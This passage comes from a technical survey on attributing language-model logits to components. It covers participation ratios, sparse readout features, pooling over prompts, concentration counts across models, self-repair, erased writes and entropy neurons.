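The raw logit, the centred logit (the winner's logit minus the vocabulary average) and the margin give different contributions for the same prediction. The table shows the absolute ratios for the example, using the three-token vocabulary from earlier. The second row uses the earlier shift, which subtracts 2 from the first entry of every unembedding row.

| Target | Five sources | Merged by layer |
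|---|---|---|
| Winner's raw logit | 3.63 | 1.22 |
| Raw logit after the shift | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Centred logit | 3.56 | 1.38 |
| Margin over the strongest rival | 4.17 | 2.13 |

The raw logit is the worst target for counting, because a common shift can give its ratio almost any value. Suppose we instead add 100 to the fourth entry of every unembedding row. Only the first attention layer writes to that entry, so its contribution grows from 0.8 to 40.8 and the ratio falls to 1.24. The model still makes the same predictions. Neither shift changes the ratio for the centred logit or the margin.

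Which of those two to use depends on the question. The margin's participation ratio also depends on which rival token is chosen. In the example, it is 3.88 against the third token.

Lieberum and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions, where Chinchilla has to name the letter of the correct answer. They considered subtracting either the mean logit of the whole vocabulary or the mean of A, B, C and D from the correct letter's logit. Subtracting the four-letter mean excludes components that only affect how the four letters compare with other tokens, such as those that make the model answer with a letter at all. They chose this mean because they wanted to know how the model picks the right letter. The result equals 3/4 of the correct letter's average margin over the three wrong ones, and the factor of 3/4 cancels in the participation ratio.

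### Splitting the unembedding instead of the stream

Direct logit attribution splits the residual stream and keeps the token's unembedding row whole. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) splits the row instead, so it lists contributions from parts of the row.

They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each unembedding row as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They call these directions readout features. In symbols,

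$$u_t = \mu + \sum_i z_{t,i}\, d_i + e_t ,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean row, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $z_{t,i}$ is how much of it the row contains, and $e_t$ is what the dictionary fails to reproduce. With $h$ for the normalised stream, feature $i$ contributes $z_{t,i}\,(h \cdot d_i)$ to the logit. The $\mu$ term gives an offset that all tokens share, so it drops out of a margin, for which the contributions are $(z_{t,i} - z_{r,i})(h \cdot d_i)$.

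Given "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 above "insect". The features contribute 20.43 and the leftover term contributes −0.06, with the largest contributions coming from features related to software defects. A list of layers or heads shows where in the network the 20.37 came from, but it can't separate the software sense of "bug" from the insect sense, because both use the same unembedding row.

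Across six models, He and colleagues needed a median of 65 to 107 features to reach 80 percent of the absolute total. These counts don't give the number of network parts involved, because one head can write along many features and many heads can write along the same feature.

Combining the two splits gives one number for each pair of source and feature. He et al. did this for a prompt about an unverified source, where Qwen3.5-2B's logit for "verify" was 4.31 higher than its logit for "assume". The final layer contributed only 0.7 to this margin. Within that layer, features for verifying and checking contributed 3.5, but features for "assume", similar verbs and other things cancelled most of it. The final layer therefore looks minor in a split by layer alone, which shows only the sum of its substantial contributions for and against "verify".

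Features are a less stable unit than heads or neurons. Two dictionaries can reconstruct the same score and divide it differently, as He and colleagues note, and the tokens of one feature may spread over several in another dictionary. If retraining the dictionary splits a feature this way, the ratio changes by the splitting rule, even though the language model is the same. Before they add the leftover term, their reconstruction has the right sign and an error below half of the true value for 72 to 81 percent of logit differences, depending on the model. In a test on five models, it did worst on the winner's margin over the runner-up, where the sign was wrong in 18 percent of cases. The sign was never wrong for the winner's logit minus the vocabulary mean. A feature count for a close margin should therefore be reported with the size of the leftover term.

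### Averaging over prompts

Researchers usually want a count for a whole task, so they have to combine results from many prompts. They can compute the ratio on each prompt and average the ratios, or average each source's contributions first and compute one ratio from those averages.

Averaging the prompts' ratios can give a different result from taking the ratio of their averaged contributions, as in the earlier example of two texts. If each prompt depends on a single, different head, and the contributions are equal, the average of the ratios is 1 but the ratio of the averaged contributions is the number of heads. The formula for splitting also covers this case, with prompts in place of sources. Jost (2007), in *Partitioning diversity into independent alpha and beta components*, gives a more general form of it for pooling ecological communities that share no species. If $N$ prompts share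 no sources, and each has the same total and a ratio of $R$, the pooled ratio is $NR$. *Representational Rényi Heterogeneity* calls this the replication principle. The pooled ratio is suitable for counting species in merged forests, but it is misleading if a researcher wants to know how many heads one prediction uses.

Averaging first can also lower the count. Suppose one head adds 1 on every prompt, and nine others each add 1 on half of the prompts and subtract 1 on the rest. The absolute ratio is 10 on each prompt. After averaging, the nine heads' contributions are zero, so the ratio is 1. Averaging is useful for finding heads that support the answer consistently, but it hides how much the contributions vary.

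How far apart the two results are depends on whether different prompts use the same sources. Li and Subramani measured this on six tasks and five models, with 1,000 prompts per task. They took the sources that appeared in the top 10 percent for at least half of a task's prompts, and asked how much of each prompt's own top 10 percent they covered. For heads and MLP layers, the median was 88.6 percent with one ranking method and 78.4 percent with the other. For individual neurons, it was 3.9 and 4.5 percent. So averaging first probably inflates a count of neurons much more than a count of heads and layers. (Both methods estimate a source's whole effect, including its effect through later layers, so the overlap for direct contributions may differ.)

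Even prompts for the same task may need to be analyzed separately. Franco (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced why attention heads attend where they do in sentences like the one about John and Mary. The circuits formed distinct clusters by prompt structure, and the heads received different signals in each cluster. Averaging over all the prompts would blend these mechanisms. A list of direct contributions might not separate them either, since a head can write the same name in response to different signals.

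### What a reported ratio must state

Participation ratios from two papers can be compared only if both papers state which sources they counted, whether those included the embedding and biases, and what target, sign convention and averaging they used. Both papers also need to report how confident the predictions were, because Oskin finds that confident predictions depend on fewer components.

Counts such as n90 also depend on the total and percentage used. Gao and Gao report that 14 heads account for half of the direct effect in Qwen3-4B and 8 do in SmolLM3-3B. At 80 percent, the counts are nearly equal, at 46 and 45. The percentage mattered less in Oskin's counts. In five of his models, using 80 percent of the net instead of 90 lowered the count by about a fifth to a quarter, and using 99 percent raised it by about the same amount.

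Lieberum and colleagues' count for Chinchilla and Oskin's for his own model look similar, at 45 and 53, but they have little in common.

| | Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | Oskin's 12-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 45 | 53 |
| Sources | 5,120 heads and 80 whole MLP layers | 9,216 attention channels and 36,864 neurons |
| Embedding | left out | left out |
| Target | correct letter minus the mean of A to D | top token minus the vocabulary mean |
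| Total | 80% of the positive contributions | 90% of the net |
| Averaging | contributions averaged over 128 prompts | median of 115 separate counts |
| Predictions | six topics the model does well on | top token has probability of at least 0.3 |

The published numbers aren't enough to convert one of these counts into the other. Papers could avoid this problem by releasing each prompt's contributions to the logits of both the winning token and its rival, split as finely as practical. Readers could then merge sources, change the target or average differently with simple arithmetic, but splitting a coarse list further would require running the model again.

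## How concentrated the contributions are in real models

Published work mostly describes concentration with threshold counts, such as the number of attention heads that supply half of a margin, rather than with participation ratios. A threshold count can't be converted into a participation ratio because it doesn't give the size of each contribution. In the language models measured this way, tens to hundreds of neurons and attention channels, out of tens or hundreds of thousands, supply most of the net contribution to one confident prediction.

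### Neurons and channels in twelve language models

Oskin made the widest comparison. He repeated the count from his own 12-layer model on twelve models that other groups had trained, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. He kept the minimum probability at 0.3 and the threshold at 90 percent of the net. In one example from his own model, the text ends "When everything is going well then you just". The model predicts "have" with a probability of 0.33, and 42 of its 46,080 components reach 90 percent of the net.

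The table gives the median count for each of the twelve models. The component totals follow from the models' shapes. The last two columns describe the components that make up the count, but are based on slightly different samples of predictions.

| Model | Components | n90 (net) | Share of all components | In the last quarter of layers | Attention channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 46,080 | 81 | 0.18% | 67% | 22% |
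| OPT 125M | 46,080 | 31 | 0.07% | 76% | 33% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 112,640 | 60 | 0.05% | 93% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 138,240 | 71 | 0.05% | 87% | 24% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 206,336 | 208 | 0.10% | 55% | 40% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 163,840 | 76 | 0.05% | 92% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 163,840 | 101 | 0.06% | 85% | 34% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 168,960 | 136 | 0.08% | 92% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 293,888 | 132 | 0.04% | 87% | 34% |
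| Llama-3.2 3B | 315,392 | 162 | 0.05% | 80% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 630,784 | 191 | 0.03% | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | 589,824 | 330 | 0.06% | 81% | 30% |

The count tends to rise with model size, but Gemma-3 1B needs more components than Llama-3.2 3B and nearly three times as many as OLMo-2 1B. Oskin notes that the share falls from about 0.2 percent in GPT-2 to a few hundredths of a percent in the largest models. He suggests that larger models are more concentrated, although he says twelve models can't support a curve. Most of the fall in share comes from GPT-2's high value, since OPT is about the same size and its share is hardly above Mistral's. Within a family the share falls with size, but not by much, from 0.05 to 0.03 percent across the three Qwen models and from 0.06 to 0.05 percent across the two Llamas.

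Chance in training also affects the count. Oskin trained his own model several times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data, and the count ranged from 45 to 107. Chance could easily explain the gap between OLMo-2's 76 and Llama-3.2 1B's 101, but probably not the much larger gap between OPT's 31 and Mistral's 330.

The count depends on the nonlinear function inside the MLP. When Oskin trained otherwise similar models with ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input, the count was 32 instead of 53. The ranges over repeated training runs did not overlap (22 to 41 with ReLU, against 45 to 107). OPT, the only one of the twelve outside models that uses ReLU, also has the lowest count. But two smoother functions, sigmoid and softplus, gave counts of 34 and 36, so ReLU's zeros can't be the whole explanation.

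A very low count can be a sign of a broken model. Three of Oskin's eight runs failed to train properly, and in the worst one a single component reached 90 percent of the net. The "participation ratio" he reports for these runs measures the dimension of the activations in the first five layers, not the number of sources. It was about 100 in the successful runs and 30 in the worst one.

The count for each prediction is small, but the components included in it vary from one prediction to the next. In the eleven models where Oskin checked, 71 to 82 percent of the distinct components appeared in the count for only one of the sampled predictions. He then took the 20 largest contributors to each of 1.5 million predictions by his own model. Together they included 65 percent of all the model's components, and 54 percent appeared at least twenty times.

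### Confidence and concentration

Oskin finds that more confident predictions depend on fewer components, both in the models he trained and in the twelve others, so he uses the same minimum probability for all of them. A lower minimum would include less confident predictions and give a larger count for the same model.

The direction of the effect is a little surprising, because a token with a larger net can need more components. Oskin compared positions where a token won with positions where the same token was a plausible candidate but lost. In his own model, it took a median of 89 components to reach 90 percent of the token's net where it won and 39 where it lost. In GPT-2 the numbers were 108 and 60, and four other models showed the same pattern. So a high logit alone doesn't explain why a confident prediction is concentrated. Its largest contributors must supply a bigger part of the net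 than those of an uncertain prediction do.

One possible explanation is that uncertain predictions look more like the noise model described earlier, in which about 290 components supply 90 percent of the highest logit's net. A strong clue in the text would then add a few large contributions to the noise and lower the count. The published counts don't test this guess.

Confidence is also a poor guide to how strongly the model supports the alternatives. At the positions where a token won, the token that lost still had 63 to 84 percent as much net contribution as the winner, depending on the model. A candidate from the model's top fifty had 43 to 79 percent as much, and a random token had none. Typically, about four to eight of the sixteen largest contributors to the winner were also among the sixteen largest contributors to the loser.

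### Attention heads

Gao and Gao treat each whole head as one source and measure its contribution to a change in logits rather than to a single logit. They compare pairs of invented-label prompts that lead to opposite answers, and record how much each head's direct contribution to the difference between the two labels' logits changes from one prompt to the other. In Qwen3-4B, the logit difference changes by 1.33 nats on average. As noted earlier, 14 heads account for half of the change and 46 for 80 percent in Qwen3-4B, compared with 8 and 45 in SmolLM3-3B.

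Qwen3-4B has 1,152 heads and SmolLM3-3B has 576, so the nearly equal counts at 80 percent are 4 percent of Qwen's heads and 8 percent of SmolLM3's. SmolLM3 is more concentrated at the top, but going from half to 80 percent takes 37 more heads in SmolLM3 and 32 in Qwen.

The contributions in Qwen come mostly from late attention layers.

| Part of Qwen3-4B | Contribution to the margin (nats) | Change when the answer switches (nats) |
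|---|---|---|
| Attention, layers 30–35 | +0.66 | −1.12 |
| Attention, layers 21–29 | +0.14 | −0.36 |
| Late MLPs | −0.11 | +0.25 |
| Whole model | +0.68 | −1.33 |

Gao and Gao also explain why so many heads take part. Individual heads already tell the two classes of sentence apart in their attention patterns, so the work isn't spread out for lack of information. But no head in Qwen adds more than 0.2 nats directly. If each head can add at most $\beta$, a margin of $M$ that comes from heads alone needs at least $M/\beta$ of them:

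$$\frac{1.3}{0.2} = 6.5,$$

so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. For a change of the same size the minimum is four, because a head can go from +0.2 to −0.2 and so move the difference by 0.4. This is only a lower limit, and the actual number is several times larger. Gao and Gao leave open why training spreads the work so widely.

In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) looked for heads that help a model answer a question from a fact hidden in a text of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The question and the fact are worded differently, so the model has to use their meaning. In six larger models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, a small number of heads had large positive scores and the great majority had scores near zero.

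These scores are not the heads' contributions to the logit, however. The method splits a head's write by source token and takes the dot product of each piece with the answer token's unembedding row, leaving out the final norm. Let $\phi_j$ be the result for position $j$. If the fact occupies $n$ of the $N$ positions, the score for one answer token is

$$\sum_{j \in \text{fact}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{fact}} \phi_j ,$$

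which compares what the head writes from the fact with what it writes from an average stretch of the same length elsewhere. Gema and colleagues then average this over answer tokens and texts. In an example they made up to illustrate the method, the 12 tokens of the fact contribute 4.7 and the other 2,988 positions contribute 58.3. The second sum shrinks to 0.23 after rescaling, so the score is about 4.5, although the head adds 63 in total.

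A head that raises the answer's logit equally from everywhere in the text would score about zero, however much it adds. The uneven scores therefore show that few heads raise the logit specifically from the relevant passage, not that few heads account for most of the answer's logit. This comparison is right for finding retrieval heads because it excludes heads that favour the answer for unrelated reasons.

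High scores also tend to occur late in the network, though not in every model. Gema and colleagues ranked groups of heads that share the same keys and values. In the three Qwen3 models, the ten highest-scoring groups were all in the last quarter of the layers. In Gemma-3-12B, they ranged from the first layer to the last.

### When one MLP supplies most of it

In some models a single MLP layer outweighs everything else. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 small transformers to classify elliptic curves, a type of equation studied in number theory, as rank 0 or rank 1. The rank is the number of independent solutions of infinite order. Each model takes as input 128 numbers computed from the curve and classifies about 99 percent of curves correctly. The models have two layers, each with four heads and an MLP of 512 neurons.

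Konda breaks the difference between the two classes' logits into ten contributions, one for each of the eight heads and two MLPs. Averaged over the 50 models, the second layer's MLP has a mean absolute contribution 3.2 times that of the first layer's MLP and 7.5 times that of an individual head.

The factor of 7.5 compares a whole MLP with one head. If all eight heads contributed the average amount, their absolute contributions would add up to slightly more than the large MLP's. But Konda also finds that the heads together account for less than 15 percent of the variance in the logits. Both results can be true if the heads add similar amounts for every curve, or if they partly cancel each other. The large MLP seems to supply most of the difference between curves, and the variance is better evidence for this than the factor of 7.5.

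The MLP's own contribution is less concentrated than one of Konda's headline results suggests. He trained a new linear classifier on the 20 neurons whose activations differed most between the two ranks. It reached an AUROC of 0.992, meaning it scored a random curve of one rank above a random curve of the other 99.2 percent of the time. He then took the 20 neurons with the largest output weights toward the logit difference and added up their contributions. This sum reached an AUROC of 0.956, and with the smallest sets of neurons the same method did no better than chance. The two methods agreed only at about 200 neurons. A few neurons contain nearly all the information about the rank, but the model's own output doesn't use them as efficiently as a new classifier can.

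A large contribution from one MLP also appears in a much bigger model. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions with a one-word answer and told it not to use that word. Rana compared prompts where the model avoided the word with prompts where it used it, matched by the word's probability without the instruction. Among prompts where that probability was at least 0.8, the last layer contributed as follows to the forbidden word's logit.

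| Last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Model used the word | Model obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | +12.4 | +9.7 |
| Attention | −0.8 | −1.2 |

This layer favours the forbidden word by 3.1 logits more in failures than in successes, and the MLP accounts for 2.7 of those logits. Without the instruction, the word's average probability was almost the same in the two groups of prompts (0.94 and 0.93). With the instruction, it was 0.86 in failures and 0.22 in successes.

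These figures describe one of 28 layers, so they don't give the MLPs' share of the whole logit. Rana also splits the raw logit, so some of the 12.4 may be an offset that the MLP adds to every token's logit. Splitting the margin between the forbidden word and the best permitted answer would show how much of the 12.4 affects the choice.

### Recalling a fact by adding several mechanisms

Work on factual recall gave an early explanation of why one answer can have many sources. Chughtai and colleagues found four kinds of contribution in a Pythia model on prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads promote facts about the subject, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others promote answers that fit the relation, in this case countries, and some heads do both. The MLPs also promote answers that fit the relation. Each mechanism may be too weak or too unspecific to produce the answer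 alone, but all four promote "Italy". Chughtai and colleagues call this the additive motif.

The contributions to any logit add up by construction, so the addition is not a discovery. The empirical claim is that the sources are of different kinds and support different sets of tokens, and that these sets overlap on the right answer.

Suppose one head adds 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and another adds 2 to those of "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then has a logit of 4, and the other two have 2 each. The participation ratio of the logit for "Italy" is 2, since both heads contribute equally. For the margin over "Spain" it is 1, because only the first head raises "Italy" more than "Spain". For the margin over "Rome" it is also 1, because only the second head raises "Italy" more than "Rome". Each margin therefore has only one source, even though "Italy" needs both heads to have the highest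 logit.

Oskin's measurements of individual neurons and channels on ordinary text are consistent with this, though they are made at a much finer level. He finds that components typically promote a group of grammatically related tokens, such as first names or units of measurement. In the prediction of "have" above, one neuron in the last layer promotes "have", "has" and "had". Only 0.1 percent of the components write just one token. When components are weighted by their contributions, the predicted token is among a component's hundred most promoted tokens in about two thirds of cases, and among its top thousand in 93 percent.

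He also measured the cosine of the angle between each write and the predicted token's direction, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine is 0.07 for a typical contributor and 0.156 for the strongest, but 0.45 for the sum of their writes. The writes are nearly at right angles to each other, so their components in other directions don't build up the way their shared component toward the predicted token does.

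Additive recall shows that recalling a single fact can involve several kinds of source. This weakens the idea that a low count indicates a memorised fact and a high count indicates reasoning. The tasks in these studies also differ in too many other ways to test the idea. A fair test would compare recall and reasoning in one model, using the same units, the same target and equally confident predictions.

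Using the count to flag errors has a similar problem, because confident predictions have lower counts and we can already read a model's confidence from its output probabilities without splitting the logit. The count would be useful only if it differed between right and wrong answers of equal confidence. Rana comes closest to testing this, since he matches failures and successes by how likely the word was before the instruction, but he compares the sizes of contributions rather than how concentrated they are.

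### Which differences come from the models

Comparisons within a single study are the safest. The counts for Oskin's twelve models differ by a factor of ten under one procedure, and his experiments show that changing the MLP function can change the count even when the training data and the rest of the architecture stay nearly the same. These differences mostly reflect the models, although the models divide their layers into different numbers of neurons and channels, and repeating the training can by itself change the count by a factor of two.

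Even within one model, the median count depends on which predictions are measured. In Oskin's own model, it is 53 on his main sample and 74 for the winning token at positions he chose because two plausible tokens competed.

Differences between studies come much more from how they count sources. For example, two of the studies examined Qwen2.5 7B, one in the original version and one after training to follow instructions. Oskin finds that 191 neurons and channels carry 90 percent of the net, and Rana finds that one MLP adds about 10 to 12 logits. These results are compatible because that MLP contains 18,944 neurons. A count by layer would treat it as one large source, while a count by neuron could spread its contribution over hundreds.

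The balance between attention and MLPs seems to depend on both the task and the quantity being split. Late attention supplies nearly all of the margin in Gao and Gao's prompts, where the model can copy the answer label from earlier in the text. The curve classifiers have no answer to copy and must compute it from the numbers, which may be why an MLP dominates there. The quantity being split can matter because an MLP that promoted both labels equally would contribute to a raw logit, like the one Rana uses, but not to the difference that Gao and Gao split.

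Late layers supply much of the direct contribution in nearly all of these models, partly because of how the models work and partly because of the method. Gema and colleagues point out that late heads have fewer layers after them to transform what they write, so their direct contributions tend to be larger whatever their role. The differences between models are more informative than the general pattern. Using the same method for both models, Oskin found that 55 percent of the counted components were in the last quarter of the layers in Gemma-3 1B, compared with 92 percent in OLMo-2 1B.

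## Why carrying a logit is not the same as causing it

A source's contribution measures only what it writes along the chosen token's direction, not how it changes what later layers write. A source with zero contribution can therefore be essential to a prediction, and removing the largest contributor may leave the predicted token unchanged.

### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose an early attention head identifies "Mary" as the answer and writes this to the residual stream along a direction orthogonal to every unembedding row. A late head reads that direction and writes a vector that raises the logit of "Mary" by 5. Direct logit attribution assigns 5 to the late head and 0 to the early one. But without the early head, the late head would have nothing to read and would not raise the logit.

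*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses three definitions from causal inference. The total effect of removing a source is the change in the logit when all later layers recompute their writes. The direct effect is the change when every other write keeps its original value. The indirect effect is the change caused only by the later layers' new writes.

Suppose we set the write of source $s$ to zero. Let $c_r$ be the contribution of a later source $r$ in the original run, and $c_r'$ its contribution in the new one. With the final norm's scale fixed, the logit falls by

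$$c_s + \sum_{r \text{ after } s} (c_r - c_r') .$$

The first term is the direct effect, which equals the contribution of $s$. The sum is the indirect effect. It is positive if later sources depended on $s$, and negative if they compensate for its loss or had been cancelling its write. The table gives each effect as a drop in the logit.

| Source removed | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
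|---|---|---|---|
| Early head that finds the answer | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Late head that writes it | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Head with a complete backup | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Head whose write a later layer erases | 5 | −5 | 0 |

The first two heads together produce only 5, but their total effects add up to 10 because each head is necessary for the same 5. Total effects are therefore not shares of the logit, and a participation ratio computed from them wouldn't count the logit's parts.

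Real circuits have more steps. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that the name mover heads, which write "Mary", depend on earlier heads that steer their attention away from the repeated name "John". Those earlier heads depend on others that detect the repetition at an earlier token position. What these other heads write at that position isn't in the final position's list of contributions.

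Oskin gives a similar example from his 12-layer model, for the prediction of "have" described earlier. Removing one attention channel in layer 1 changes the prediction. That channel feeds a neuron in layer 10, which feeds a neuron in layer 11 that promotes "have" above every other token. The layer-11 neuron's contribution includes the result of this chain.

### Redundancy and fragility

A high participation ratio means that no single source supplies much of the logit, but the prediction may still fail if one source is removed. Suppose ten late heads contribute 1 each and all copy their information from one early head. The ratio is 10, yet removing the early head takes away the whole logit. Even if the ten heads work independently, losing any one of them lowers the logit from 10 to 9, which changes the answer if another token's logit is 9.5.

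A low participation ratio doesn't show that a prediction is fragile. One head may supply the whole logit while a second head would write the same thing if the first failed. The ratio is 1, but removing the first head doesn't change the logit. The second head can't be detected from the contributions because it contributes zero in the original run.

To test for redundancy or fragility, researchers therefore have to remove parts and run the model again.

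### Removing and keeping components

Oskin ran such tests on his own model, where a median of 53 components reach 90 percent of the net. He removed the components with the largest contributions at the predicting position and let the rest recompute. If only direct effects mattered, the target logit would fall by the sum of the removed contributions. It fell by 42 percent of that sum when he removed 4 components, 50 percent when he removed 16, and 47 percent when he removed 64.

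The contributions still contain useful information about cause. When Oskin deleted components one at a time, the resulting loss had a correlation of 0.60 with the component's share of the contributions. Deleting a component with less than 5 percent of the total removed about a third of a logit, while deleting one with more than 15 percent removed over two logits.

Removing components in order of contribution, largest first, changed the prediction after a median of 13 removals. Removing the same number at random rarely changed it. The median excludes predictions that never changed when the largest contributions were removed first, and removing fewer than 13 components might be enough if they were chosen differently. The ranking uses direct contributions, so an early component that acts through others may rank too low to be removed in the test.

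Oskin also ran the opposite test, keeping a few components and setting every other neuron and attention channel at that position to zero. He searched for small sets that still produced the same token. The search started from the components whose removal changed the prediction, added back earlier components that supply them, and then dropped every component that wasn't needed to produce the token. He excluded the predictions that the embedding could make alone. Among the 115 remaining predictions for which the search succeeded, the median set had 8 components. Eight random components never reproduced the prediction, and the 8 with the largest contributions did so in only 7 percent of cases.

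The largest contributors probably fail because many depend on earlier components that the test has set to zero. A late neuron can add a lot to the logit for "have" in the full model but hardly fire without its inputs. When Oskin removed the earlier components he had identified as a component's main inputs, that component's activation fell by two thirds.

The prediction survives the loss of 12 components, yet 8 components can produce it on their own. This is possible because setting everything else to zero also removes the support for rival tokens and most of the opposition to the winner. The 8 components only have to rank the right token first, without restoring its original logit.

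These tests also provide direct evidence of redundancy. Oskin repeated the search from random starting components and often found a different set. When both searches succeeded, the two sets had no component in common about a fifth of the time. So the model sometimes has several separate ways to reach the same answer at a position.

Oskin acknowledges limits to the figure of 8. The search uses the known answer at every step, and it may miss smaller sets. The 8 components are also enough only at one token position, not in the whole model, because the other positions still compute normally and attention can bring in their results.

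### Self-repair

Oskin attributes the shortfall in the removal test to self-repair, in which later components change their writes and make up for part of what the model lost. Wang and colleagues saw this in 2022 when they disabled name movers in GPT-2 small and other heads, which they called backup heads, took over part of the work.

McGrath and colleagues studied the effect in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt and measured how much every later layer's contribution changed. For most layers and prompts, the layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also damage the layers that depend on it.

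Two changes explain this. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the attention output of layer 18 in one example, the attention in layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The late MLPs, which lower the winning token's logit in the intact model, also lowered it less after the replacement. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

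Attention contributes more to the compensation when an early layer is removed. At layer 23 of 32, where the compensation followed the size of the loss most closely, almost all of it came from the MLPs. An MLP that subtracts in proportion to what it receives will subtract less when it receives less, so no backup has to take over in that case. "Self-repair" is a slightly misleading name for this, although the logit recovers either way.

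Rushing and Nanda also reported self-repair in attention layers, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). It is unclear why models develop it. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout, a training method that randomly sets activations to zero and so rewards having backups, but the Chinchilla model shows self-repair and was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would also reward backups.

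Because of self-repair, removing a head doesn't conclusively show whether it caused a prediction. If a head wrote the answer in the original run, but a backup would have written it had the head been removed, the head's total effect is small. It still seems wrong to say the head did nothing. The head's contribution describes what it did in that run, and its total effect measures how much the outcome depended on it.

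### Writes that later layers erase

A large contribution can also come from a write that never affects the prediction, because a later layer removes it. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a small model with four layers. They tracked how much of each component's write $b$ remained in the later residual stream $a$, using the projection ratio

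$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2} .$$

This is 1 if the write is fully present and 0 if nothing remains along its direction. (It has nothing to do with the participation ratio, although both have the abbreviation PR.)

For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91 percent of the first head's write. To test whether these six heads were responding to that write, Janiak and colleagues subtracted it from what they copied. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on the first head's write.

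In the list of contributions, the writer and its erasers appear to oppose each other strongly. Their contributions to the margin had a correlation of −0.70 across many predictions, and the erasers removed about 61 percent of the head's apparent contribution on average.

Janiak and colleagues then built prompts on which direct logit attribution fails. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". The first-layer head makes a sizeable contribution to the margin of "bottom" over "top". But its contribution stayed the same when they gave it unrelated text, so that contribution can't have depended on the sentence. The same test greatly changed the contributions of the other heads they tried.

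An erased write can distort the participation ratio in either direction. If ten sources contribute 1 each, adding a writer with 1 and an eraser with −1 raises the absolute ratio from 10 to 12, although the pair has no net effect. If the pair contributes 10 and −10 instead, the ratio falls to 4.3. Merging the pair into one source would restore the ratio to 10. Experiments like the one by Janiak and colleagues can identify which sources to merge, because they show how the eraser's write changes when the writer's is missing.

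Partial erasure seems to be common in larger models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the writes of neighbouring layers in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's write tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, mostly in the first two thirds of the network. The cosine between the two writes averaged about −0.2, so the second cancels about a fifth of the first if they are equally long.

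The later layer responds to the earlier one. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled the earlier write in the next layer's input, the next layer opposed it more strongly. This correction almost fully reverses some directions and reinforces others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones, but they didn't test this explanation.

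They also found no such pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, so results from GPT-2 may understate how much the layers' contributions cancel in other models. The effect on a particular logit could still be small, because opposite writes produce opposite contributions only if they have a component along that token's direction. The corrections are also weakest in the late layers, which usually supply much of the direct contribution.

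### Neurons that act through the final norm

Some neurons affect the prediction without writing along a token's direction or changing a later layer. Stolfo and colleagues studied these "entropy neurons" in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). The neurons write mostly along directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. Their writes make the residual stream longer, so the final norm divides everything by a larger number. This moves the logits closer together and makes the model less confident.

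In the earlier two-layer example, where the final residual stream was $(4, 2, 2, 1)$, suppose a sixth source writes $(0, 0, 0, 4)$. Both unembedding rows are zero in the last entry, so the new source contributes zero to both logits, and the participation ratio stays the same. But the new source raises the scale from 2.5 to 3.5, which reduces the winner's margin from 0.8 to 0.57. The winner is then 1.8 times as likely as its rival instead of 2.2 times.

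Normalization also complicates removal tests. Removing components usually shortens the residual stream, so normalization scales up what remains. Part of the shortfall that Oskin attributes to self-repair may come from this rescaling. The problem is worse in GPT-2, where removing the largest contributors raised the winning token's raw logit.

Oskin therefore judges damage by the margin. The norm still has some influence, because a change of scale multiplies the margin, but rescaling can't reverse the margin's sign. So whether the prediction changed is a safer measure than how far the margin fell.

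### Functional contributions and tolerated noise

A contribution may affect the output and still serve no purpose. A model represents far more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so their directions overlap. As a result, a connection that helps in one context can create others that are useless or harmful. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 study from Anthropic, calls these unwanted connections interference weights and looks for them in a one-layer transformer.

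In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". Yet the strongest connection from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make the model worse. It remains after training because "IN" and "utions" share the residual stream with thousands of other tokens, and other parts of the model outweigh it.

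The study separates two properties of a connection. Its effectiveness is roughly how much it changes the output probabilities. For a connection that adds $a_t$ to the logit of each token $t$, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}_p(a)\big] ,$$

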